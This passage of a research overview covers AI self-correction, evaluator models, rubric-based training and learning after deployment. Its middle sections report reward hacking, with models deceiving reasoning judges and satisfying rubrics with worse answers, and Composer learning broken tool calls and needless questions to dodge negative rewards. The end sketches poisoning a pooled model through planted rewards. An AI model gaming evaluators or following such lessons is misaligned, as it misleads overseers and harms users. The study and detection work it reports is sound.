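With an error in 1% of steps, the horizon is 69 steps at 50% success and 22 at 80%, a ratio of about 3.1. With the review that repairs 72% of errors and spoils no correct steps, the horizons rise to about 247 and 80 steps, but the ratio is still 3.1. In this simple model, self-correction lengthens both horizons by the same factor.

METR's first results, from March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. This fourfold gap shows that success on hour-long tasks was a poor guide to dependable work, but it doesn't show that the model was bad at correcting itself. If one task in fifteen, at every length, had been completely beyond the model, the ratio would rise from 3.1 to about four with no change in self-correction.

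*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) makes a related distinction between METR's measure, which covers whole tasks, and the rate of errors at each step. A model could reach a longer horizon because it makes fewer errors, repairs them better, or has more outside evidence, such as tests it can run. METR's horizons would help isolate self-correction only if the same model did the same tasks with and without the chance to revise earlier steps.

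### What a model would do differently

A model with good self-correction could work unattended for longer. In the example above, someone who wanted an 80% chance of success could leave it for about 80 steps before checking its work, up from 22. It would make fewer confident errors, because it would notice problems such as conflicting figures and either resolve or report them. It would also backtrack more often, sometimes dropping an approach after an hour and returning to the last result it had reason to trust.

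Review would take more computing per attempt. Suppose reviewing a step takes as much computing as doing it, so that a job of 100 steps takes 200 units instead of 100. Without review, 37% of jobs succeed, so each success takes about 273 units. With review and a 76% success rate, each takes about 265. The higher success rate roughly offsets the extra computing, and review is worth more still if nobody can easily tell which jobs have failed. But if the model also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps, each success takes about 435 units. Developers would do better to have the model review only the steps where errors are likely or serious.

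### Telling correction from trying again

A model can turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck on another attempt, so a test of self-correction should compare reviewing an answer with making fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, is hard to beat. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% on school mathematics when three copies of it debated and produced six answers in total. A majority vote among six independent answers scored 85.3%, so the apparent benefit of debate came only from the extra attempts.

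Kumar and colleagues' model passed a similar test. Voting among 32 independent answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Generating 16 answers and revising each once, which also makes 32 answers, raised it by 10.5 points. This is good evidence of real self-correction, although it comes from mathematics problems and a single model trained to correct itself.

To test self-correction on long tasks, researchers could save an agent's work partway through many runs, some with errors and some without. One copy of the agent would review the saved work and continue, without being told whether it contained errors. Another would start the task again with the same token budget and no access to that work. The errors should be the agent's own, since models can react differently to planted ones. Scorers who knew where each error was would record whether the reviewing copy found it, fixed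 everything that depended on it and left correct work alone.

Comparing early errors with late ones would make the result easier to interpret. If the mistake is at step 90 of 100, a model that finds the mistake can keep the first 89 steps, while a model that starts again must repeat them and may make new errors. Real self-correction should therefore help most, compared with fresh attempts, when errors come late. If the reviewing copy does no better than the fresh one even on late errors, its corrections are probably just further attempts.

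## Can separate evaluator models judge work that has no answer key?

When a model reviews its own work, its misunderstandings can hide its errors. A separate evaluator model may not share those misunderstandings, and its developer can train it purely to judge. If evaluators were good enough, developers could also use them to train models on work that no program can check, such as business advice and research plans.

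### Four kinds of evaluator

Suppose the accountant's model writes a memo on whether her company should lease or buy its vans. A reward model would read the memo and return a single number. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that its scores r predict which one people prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A memo that scores two points more than another should win about 88% of such comparisons.

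A critic writes objections instead, for instance that the memo ignores the vans' resale value. A judge with a rubric checks the memo against each written criterion, such as "compares costs over five years", and decides which ones it meets. An evaluator agent can use tools, so it could open the spreadsheet behind the memo, change the interest rate and see whether the recommendation still holds.

Developers can use any of these in training or at run time. In training, the verdict becomes a reward used to update the weights of the model that wrote the memo. At run time, the weights stay fixed, and developers use the verdict only to pick the best of several memos or send one back for revision. If the evaluator makes a mistake at run time, one bad memo gets through, but if it repeats that mistake during training, the model learns to write more memos like it.

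### When judging is easier than producing

An evaluator can be useful even if it could not have done the work itself. In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues showed that models can recognise a fact before they can recall it. They give several reasons why judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Recognising a name takes only a yes-or-no decision, while recalling it requires producing the right sequence of tokens. Many computational problems have answers that are hard to find but quick to check. People can recognise great prose that they could not write, and models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own.

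The experiments measured the advantage only for facts. When the researchers then trained models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answers for the most obscure items. As coverage of a subject increased, they became able to recognise answers before they could recall them. So an evaluator can help with material that a model has partly learned, but probably not with material it has barely seen.

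Work is harder to judge when its quality depends on what happens later. A reader can quickly check whether a research plan includes a control group, but not whether the idea behind it will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) showed that even experts can be far wrong. Before anyone had tried the ideas, expert reviewers gave AI-written research ideas an average of 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and ideas from human researchers 4.83. Then 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers who didn't know its origin scored the results. The average score for AI ideas fell to 4.13, while the average for human ideas barely changed, at 4.78.

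The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may produce better ones. But the error was in the experts' first ratings, so an evaluator trained to predict them would have learned to overrate the AI's ideas.

Model judges also have weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviewers, models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments suggests that judging work isn't always easier than producing it.

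### The limit on repeated sampling

The simplest way to use an evaluator at run time is to keep generating answers until it accepts one. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

P(right, given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 20% of answers are right and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. More attempts make the evaluator more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With the same evaluator, if only 2% of answers are right, that probability drops to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or 16%.

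Reducing b helps far more than raising a. In the harder case, an evaluator that accepted every right answer would raise the figure only from 16% to 17%. To reach 90%, the evaluator would have to accept no more than about 0.2% of wrong answers, instead of 10%. Requiring a second evaluator with the same error rates to agree would raise the figure to 62% if the two made mistakes independently, but would not help if they made the same mistakes.

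Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming, where software tests served as the evaluator. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed a benchmark's basic tests but failed more thorough ones, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers added a penalty for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are more likely to be wrong. In the 16% case above, using an accepted answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 18% of the benefit from a right one.

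The limit does not apply to proof checkers, because they never accept an invalid proof, so b is zero. This matters most when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that when a model answered each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times, it solved many of them only occasionally. A perfect checker would find those few right answers, but an evaluator that also accepted 10% of the wrong ones would return far more wrong answers than right ones.

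### Objections that keep a model working

The formula assumes that each attempt is as good as the last, but a critic could improve the next attempt by explaining what went wrong. Zhao, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They trained small open models to forget well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, then gave them problems that called for the forgotten algorithm. When a solution failed its software tests, a critic tried to explain why.

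The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaged over 20 algorithms. Coverage is the share of algorithms that the model recovered at least once in 128 trials.

| Critic | Successful trials | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 50% |
| The same model | 30.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model | 36.6% | 50% |

Without a critic, the model wrote less after each failure and sometimes gave up, which the researchers call "thought collapse". A critic kept it working and made it succeed more often, but did not help it recover any additional algorithms.

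A general hint about the approach raised coverage to 65%, and step-by-step instructions raised it to 100%. The model could therefore write a working program for every algorithm once it had the idea. The critics seem to have helped the model persist and make repairs more than come up with new ideas. This evidence comes from a model with only four billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way.

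### Training on written criteria

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on work without an answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the method for questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then decides which criteria each attempt meets, and the resulting score is the reward.

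With numerical weights, the score is:

score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable ones avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose the rubric for the van memo gives 5 points for comparing costs over five years, 3 for including resale value and 2 for avoiding claims without a source. A memo that compares the costs and sources every claim but omits resale value scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

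Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied this to research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. At Meta, they had a model extract research goals from thousands of published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan for each goal. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The copy could judge plans better than it could write them because it saw the criteria, which came from the finished research.

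The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the old plans. They thought the new plans were more thorough and more likely to produce good results. But they more often preferred the old plans for feasibility and clarity of execution, and chose the new ones on feasibility only 36% of the time.

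This is some of the best evidence that rubrics can improve work that has no answer key, because the final judges were people who hadn't taken part in the training. But they judged only the plans, which nobody carried out. Given the results of Si and colleagues, the experts' belief that the new plans would lead to better research is weak evidence that they would.

Training on medical papers also improved plans for machine-learning research by 15%, as scored by a jury of frontier models. The trained model may have become better at planning in general, or better at satisfying model judges in general. The jury agreed only modestly with the experts, at about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

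### How a model learns to please its evaluator

An evaluator's random mistakes mostly slow training down, because they cancel out over many attempts. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. For example, the evaluator described earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the wrong answers it accepts are exactly those written in a confident, polished style, a polished wrong answer always scores 1, while a right answer scores 0.9 on average.

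A crude model of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^score in every round, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Right answers | Polished wrong answers | Average score from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 59% | 35% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 48% | 52% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 25% | 75% | 0.97 |
| 40 | 4% | 96% | 1.00 |

At first, training makes the model much better because it removes obviously wrong answers. Later it replaces right answers with polished wrong ones, while the evaluator's scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. Past a certain point, as scores from one reward model rose, scores from a better one fell.

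Rubrics do not prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The researchers trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

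The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of cases, a criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit for only one. Agreement between two evaluators is therefore less reassuring than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

Even with the strong judge, the model learned to satisfy the rubric in ways that made its answers worse. The frontier panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

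Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubric's weighting explains this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. The evidence is a correlation, and the final judges were models, so they may share some preferences that doctors would not.

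These results look worse than the Meta experiment's, and training choices may explain part of the difference. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words. They chose the model from step 100 after seeing a stronger judge's scores start to diverge from the training judge's at around step 120. In the Scale AI experiment, answers became much longer during training.

Training a model with an evaluator that reasons before scoring can lead to higher scores, but the model may earn them through deception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models. The models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell when the judges didn't reason, but became very high when they did. The researchers read the high-scoring models' answers and found that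 these models were deceiving GPT-OSS-120B as well as the small judges.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. A model with eight billion weights won around 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. So a high score doesn't prove that the work is better, even if the evaluator played no part in training. A good test result also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is safe to train against. After training, the judges that reasoned and those that didn't differed in how well they matched GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers, but they differed much more in their effects on the models they trained.

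### Attempts to prevent it

Stronger evaluators and early stopping both reduce the problem, but developers need to know when to stop, and at the frontier there may be no stronger model to use as a check. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside evaluator. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As training instils what the rubric describes, the two probabilities move closer. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. It would not reveal flaws in the rubric itself.

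Other methods change the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one fixed template. This can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. If all the criteria have equal weight, an answer's average score over many random removals equals its score on the full rubric, so any benefit must come from making the reward less predictable.

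*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check. For each remaining criterion, it shows the judge only the material needed to assess it. For the van memo, a program could check the arithmetic, and the judge would see the passage on resale value but not the confident introduction. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, which comes closest to addressing the problem of missing criteria.

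Some researchers focus on detecting reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes planting known biases in an evaluator to study how models come to exploit them. It lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the usual exploits. Developers can watch for these, but a model may find an exploit that nobody has listed.

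Using evaluators alongside checkable rewards seems more promising than relying on evaluators alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment that combined checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either did separately.

### What developers are known to use

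Evaluator models already help train released systems, although developers publish few details. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used a "Universal Verifier" to improve GPT-5 and calls good verifiers crucial to recent progress, but it does not describe how OpenAI's verifier works or how much it improved the model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was an early method similar to rubric training. It used one fixed set of principles for all tasks, whereas newer methods use criteria written for each prompt.

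Zhao and colleagues point to recent research systems with built-in verifiers that work at run time, including the mathematics agent Aletheia. Checking is much less developed in most automated research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new. None of the systems built on language models had an externally validated check inside its research loop.

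The computing that better evaluators need may also limit how widely developers use them. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges that reasoned needed at least as much computing as the models being trained, because they had to grade every attempt. Epoch AI notes that checking a long piece of work takes long reasoning, so progress in long-context memory would also make evaluators more useful.

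### What a model would do differently

A model trained by a good evaluator would anticipate objections. Without being asked, it would include resale value in the van memo and design a research plan to rule out other explanations. At run time, an evaluator agent could rerun the memo's calculations and send the memo back if its recommendation depended on one doubtful figure. The accountant would see fewer drafts and have less to correct in each.

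A model that had learned to score well with a poor evaluator would produce work that looked much the same at first. Its memo would cover every expected topic, include the usual warnings and sound thorough. But it would also be longer and contain more false statements, and the accountant might take months to discover that the advice was no better. The trained model's plans in the Meta experiment may show both real improvement and this effect, because experts found them more rigorous but also needlessly complicated.

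### What would settle it

Someone has to use the work and measure the results. For research plans, a good experiment would combine the two studies above. For each goal, one team would carry out the original model's plan and another would carry out the trained model's, with plans assigned at random. Reviewers would then score the findings without knowing which model wrote each plan.

This would take a lot of work. The experts' ratings of the Meta plans differed by 0.58 points out of 10. If the results differed by that much, and varied between projects about as much as individual reviews did in the study by Si and colleagues, researchers would need roughly 190 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At about 100 hours a project, that is some 38,000 hours. METR's findings on week-long tasks suggest that AI agents may soon be able to do much of the work.

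Business advice is easier to test when the outcome is known within months. A company could ask both versions of a model for sales forecasts and later compare them with actual sales. The test needs many similar cases because, as with elections, a single outcome is weak evidence of which version forecasts better.

In either kind of test, researchers should compare several versions of the model from the same training run, because training can improve the work at first and then over-optimise for the evaluator's score. They should plot the training evaluator's score, the score from an evaluator that wasn't used in training, and the measured results. If only the training evaluator's score keeps rising, the model is exploiting that evaluator. If both scores rise while the results stay flat or get worse, the evaluators are missing the same flaws.

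## Can a deployed model learn in its weights without losing old skills?

If users or an evaluator model can score a model's everyday work, a developer can train the model on that work after release. But this training changes weights that the model's other skills also depend on, so training on one company's accounts can damage skills unrelated to accounting.

### What one update changes

Suppose a developer trains the accountant's correction into the weights. The training example is her question about first-quarter sales, followed by an answer that starts the quarter in April. The loss is the same −log p as in pretraining, now computed for this answer. The training software computes the gradient g, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a small step the other way:

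θ′ = θ − ηg

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η sets the step size. After enough steps, the model answers "April" without a note.

Now suppose someone at another firm, whose year does start in January, asks the same question. Let h be the gradient for the correct answer. The step changes the loss on that answer by about −η(g·h), where g·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. With only two weights, if g = (3, 1) and h = (−2, 1), then g·h = −5 and the loss for the other firm rises by about 5η. The product is likely to be negative here, because the simplest way to make April more likely for one company is to make it more likely for all of them.

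Each pretraining step averages over text from many sources, so a change that helps with one source but hurts the rest mostly cancels out. When a model trains only on one customer's corrections, no other examples counteract changes that damage its other skills. Over many steps, this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the model learned earlier.

The developer also has to decide how widely a lesson should apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single user reply can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If the accountant writes that the board hated the pie chart, she might mean that this board dislikes pie charts, or only that this chart was hard to read.

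### Twenty facts, one after another

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting with 20 invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on one fact at a time, starting each round from the weights produced by the previous one. They then asked the model, without putting the fact in its context window, either to state the fact or to use it, for instance to explain how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

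The experiment compared two kinds of training material for each fact. One repeated the same sentence in two formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After all 20 rounds, the model trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With another set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

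Whether a fact survived depended mainly on how the model learned later facts. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. When the later facts came as repeated sentences, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When they came as varied examples, it answered 44% to 48%. A developer therefore can't protect a lesson just by teaching it well, because retention also depends on how the model learns later lessons. Repeated sentences may cause more forgetting partly because they move the weights further, which the researchers did not control for.

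Some of the lost knowledge was probably still in the weights. When a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact usually remained more probable than before training. The median such fact kept 69% of its original increase in log-probability. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so newer facts seem to have interfered with answers about older ones.

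Unrelated skills also got worse. On 100 questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a format, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 rounds of *varied* examples. An accountant could easily make 20 corrections in a week. But most of the invented facts contradicted facts the model had already learned, so ordinary corrections might do less harm.

### Ways to protect old skills

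Replay mixes old material into each new update. In the example of the two firms, the step would use g + h instead of g alone, so the change would have to suit both. In the technical report *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught models several sets of facts in sequence. After five later updates, a model without replay retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Replaying a sample of the earlier material raised this to 84.8%. Even with replay, the model recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% when trained on them all at once.

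Large developers can add new subjects to a model by using replay, which means including some of the original training text in the new training. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites an experiment in which models with up to ten billion weights learned new collections of text and lost almost no performance on the original material. The researchers replayed a small amount of the original text and raised the learning rate again before training.

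However, a company that adapts someone else's model may not have the original training text, and replaying customers' conversations requires storing them. Full replay also takes more compute with each update. If each weekly update repeated everything from earlier weeks, a year of updates would process 1,378 weeks' worth of material instead of 52.

Low-rank adaptation limits how an update can change the model. Suppose a layer's weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many as W. Deleting B and A restores the old model exactly, if the developer has kept them separate from W.

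This doesn't prevent updates from interfering with one another. The 1% and 46% results both came from low-rank updates that O'Neill and colleagues merged into the model after each fact. They also tried making each update respond to different directions in the layer's input than earlier updates did. On questions that required using earlier facts, accuracy was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show a benefit.

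Another way to reduce forgetting is to train the model on its own outputs. Training on text written by someone else shifts the model towards that writer's style as well as teaching the intended lesson. The model's own answers already match how it usually responds, so training on them can preserve more of its existing behaviour.

Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher has the accountant's correction in its context window, and the student, which starts as the same model, doesn't. For each next token, training lowers:

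loss = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

The sum is over every possible token v, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for v and q(v) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two distributions match, so the student learns to behave as if it could see the correction. This is one way to do the conversion from context to weights that Samuel Hammond expects.

When O'Neill and colleagues had the teacher write the answers in advance, the student later answered 13% of questions about earlier facts correctly. When the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied the probabilities, it got 31% right with this formula and 27% with p and q exchanged. Training on the student's own answers therefore helped, but ordinary training on varied examples did better, at 46%.

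Self-distillation seems more useful for keeping skills. Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. At each stage, they used a copy of the model from before that stage as the teacher, to pull the student back towards its earlier behaviour. This was the only one of the eight methods they tested that finished at or above the original model's level on all three tasks.

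*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) turns this kind of training into a cycle. Software on the user's side records the model's work, and a server extracts lessons from the records and trains them into the weights. The user gets the updated model, which produces better records for the next round.

### Reinforcement learning from live feedback

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a deployed model usually gets only one attempt at a customer's request. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns from single attempts. It stores each recent attempt with its score and trains on it several times while the model continues to serve users. Then it loads the new low-rank weights into the running model. Reusing attempts lets the model learn more from limited experience, whereas the replay described above protects old skills.

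Fallah and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-8B obeyed a complex set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. They split 100 scenarios into five groups of 20 and tested Qwen3-8B after it had learned from each group.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Success on all groups at the end | Points lost on earlier groups |
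|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO, another such method | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation with feedback | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The final scores include scenarios that the model trained on, so the unseen groups give a fairer comparison. Self-distillation also beat examples in context on those groups, by 33 points. The last column covers only earlier scenarios of the same task, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at other skills, such as mathematics.

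With REINFORCE++, raising the maximum age of reused attempts to 25 updates improved results, but training became unstable at 50. Attempts that old came from a model too different from the current one.

### Comparing context with weights

Context did much better in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and UC San Diego. Qwen3.5-9B worked through 109 tasks in four environments: a software project, a set of file-handling apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

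Without adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of earlier attempts in the context window raised this to 49.4%, while updating the weights with GRPO raised it only to 37.0%. Self-distillation alone gave 27.1%, slightly worse than no adaptation. The best combination, records plus GRPO, reached 51.6%. The 2.2-point gain over records alone could be due to chance, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four ways of choosing which records to keep.

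The weight updates seem to have restored the model's habit of checking its work. With only records of earlier work, it looked up much less documentation and finished sooner, but it also skipped checks that the current task required. On the database, it increasingly submitted answers without running a query. When GRPO also updated its weights, it still looked up little documentation but went back to checking its work. On a task that involved splitting an electricity bill between roommates, it passed 10 of 16 attempts with records alone and all 16 with GRPO as well. The share of attempts in which it read back the payment requests before submitting rose from 6% to 44%.

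Self-distillation, which did best in the rule-following test, did worst here. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that the teacher may pass on bad shortcuts. A teacher that has already seen a successful solution doesn't need to explore, and a student that copies it may stop exploring even though it doesn't know the solution. Self-distillation may have worked so well in the rule-following test because the right behaviour was similar in every scenario and the model didn't need to look anything up.

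GRPO also had the advantage of learning from 16 attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Real work rarely offers this, so the result doesn't answer Patel's objection about tasks that happen only once. On the other hand, each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks. Over thousands of tasks, the records would no longer fit in the context window, and lasting weight changes might matter more.

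Harrington and colleagues compared the two approaches on other kinds of change. In the sequence of three skills, GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% on financial questions and then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. They also trained models on four monthly versions of Wikipedia to see whether the models could learn the facts that had changed and keep the rest. They scored answers with F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one from 0 to 1.

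GEPA learned the changed facts best but scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model without a similar trade-off. None of the eight methods searched a store of current articles, the obvious way to handle changing facts without training, so the experiment is a poor test of how much context can help with such facts.

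The third test asked whether a share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after a company's annual filing. After training on successive years from 2015 to 2020, the model using self-distillation scored about 62% on later years, while the two methods that edited instructions got worse. Few later years were left to test by then, so the 62% is weak evidence.

In the last test, agents performed linked tasks in a simulated Gmail account, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training an eight-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful work raised its success from zero to 40.0%. The models and sources of experience differed, so these results don't show whether the playbook or the training works better.

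| Experiment | Model | Result | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, using 20 invented facts | Qwen3-4B | 77% with the fact in context, about 46% from the weights | Context is enough |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, 109 agent tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4% with context, 37.0% with weight updates, 51.6% with both | Mostly context |
| Fallah and colleagues, obeying rules under attack | Qwen3-8B | 61.2% with weight updates on unseen groups, 28.3% with context | Weights must change |
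| Harrington and colleagues, three skills in sequence | Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation kept its gains, edited instructions lost most of theirs | Weights must change |
| Harrington and colleagues, changed facts | Qwen3-8B | Edited instructions learned more but damaged other facts | Neither |
| Harrington and colleagues, share prices | Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation did better on later years | Weights must change, weakly |
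| Harrington and colleagues, linked Gmail tasks | 32 billion weights for context, 8 billion for weight updates | Both improved | Neither |

The results suggest that context works best for particular information, such as where a project keeps its files, while weight updates help more with habits that should apply everywhere, such as resisting manipulation or checking an answer. The accountant's April rule belongs in a note, but learning to ask each new client when its year starts might belong in the weights. This interpretation rests on a few experiments on small models, and a frontier model might acquire such habits from a few lines of instructions.

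### Products that train on their users' work

Cursor's code-completion model learns from all its users, and the company also trains its coding agent, Composer, on their work. It collects billions of tokens from people's work with Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, and trains the model on them. Cursor says it uses real interactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described the system in March 2026 and can release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours.

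Cursor pools experience across customers, so each update goes into one shared model. According to Cursor's announcement, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it isn't a frontier model that Cursor trained from scratch.

The reported gains are small but useful. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures measure how people used Composer and how fast it was, so they don't show whether the model lost skills that its users rarely need.

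Datawizz (2026), which sells software for specialised models, offers a more private arrangement in which each customer can retrain its own model on records from its own use. In a customer-support product, for instance, an employee's edit to a suggested reply indicates which wording is better, and a reopened ticket counts as a failure. Customers choose how often to retrain. Datawizz's announcement includes no measurements of how much any model improved.

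The idea of a chatbot that learns from its users predates both products. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which examines when user feedback improves a small model and when the model gets worse, cites Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3.

Neither Cursor's nor Datawizz's system gives a model the continuous, independent learning that Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind, because a company still produces and releases each version. The difference may matter little to a Composer user, since the model she uses in the evening can have learned from work that other people did in the morning. But she still doesn't have a model that becomes especially good at her own job.

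### Skills, mistakes and secrets that last

A model that learned privately from the accountant would learn to check the figures she always questions before she asked. Another firm's copy would learn different habits, so the two might give different answers to the same question. If one copy made a strange mistake, the developer might be unable to reproduce it on any other copy.

Pooling would spread useful lessons much faster. If one customer's agent learned to handle a new tax form, every customer could benefit the next day. But a bad lesson would spread just as quickly. Composer, for example, learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

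An attacker could create the same problem by planting lessons, for example by opening many accounts and rewarding the model whenever it recommended a harmful piece of software. If the developer updated the model every five hours and discovered the attack after 30 days, there would have been 144 new versions by then. The developer could go back to a version from before the attack, but it would then lose a month of learning from honest users or have to repeat the training without the attacker's data.

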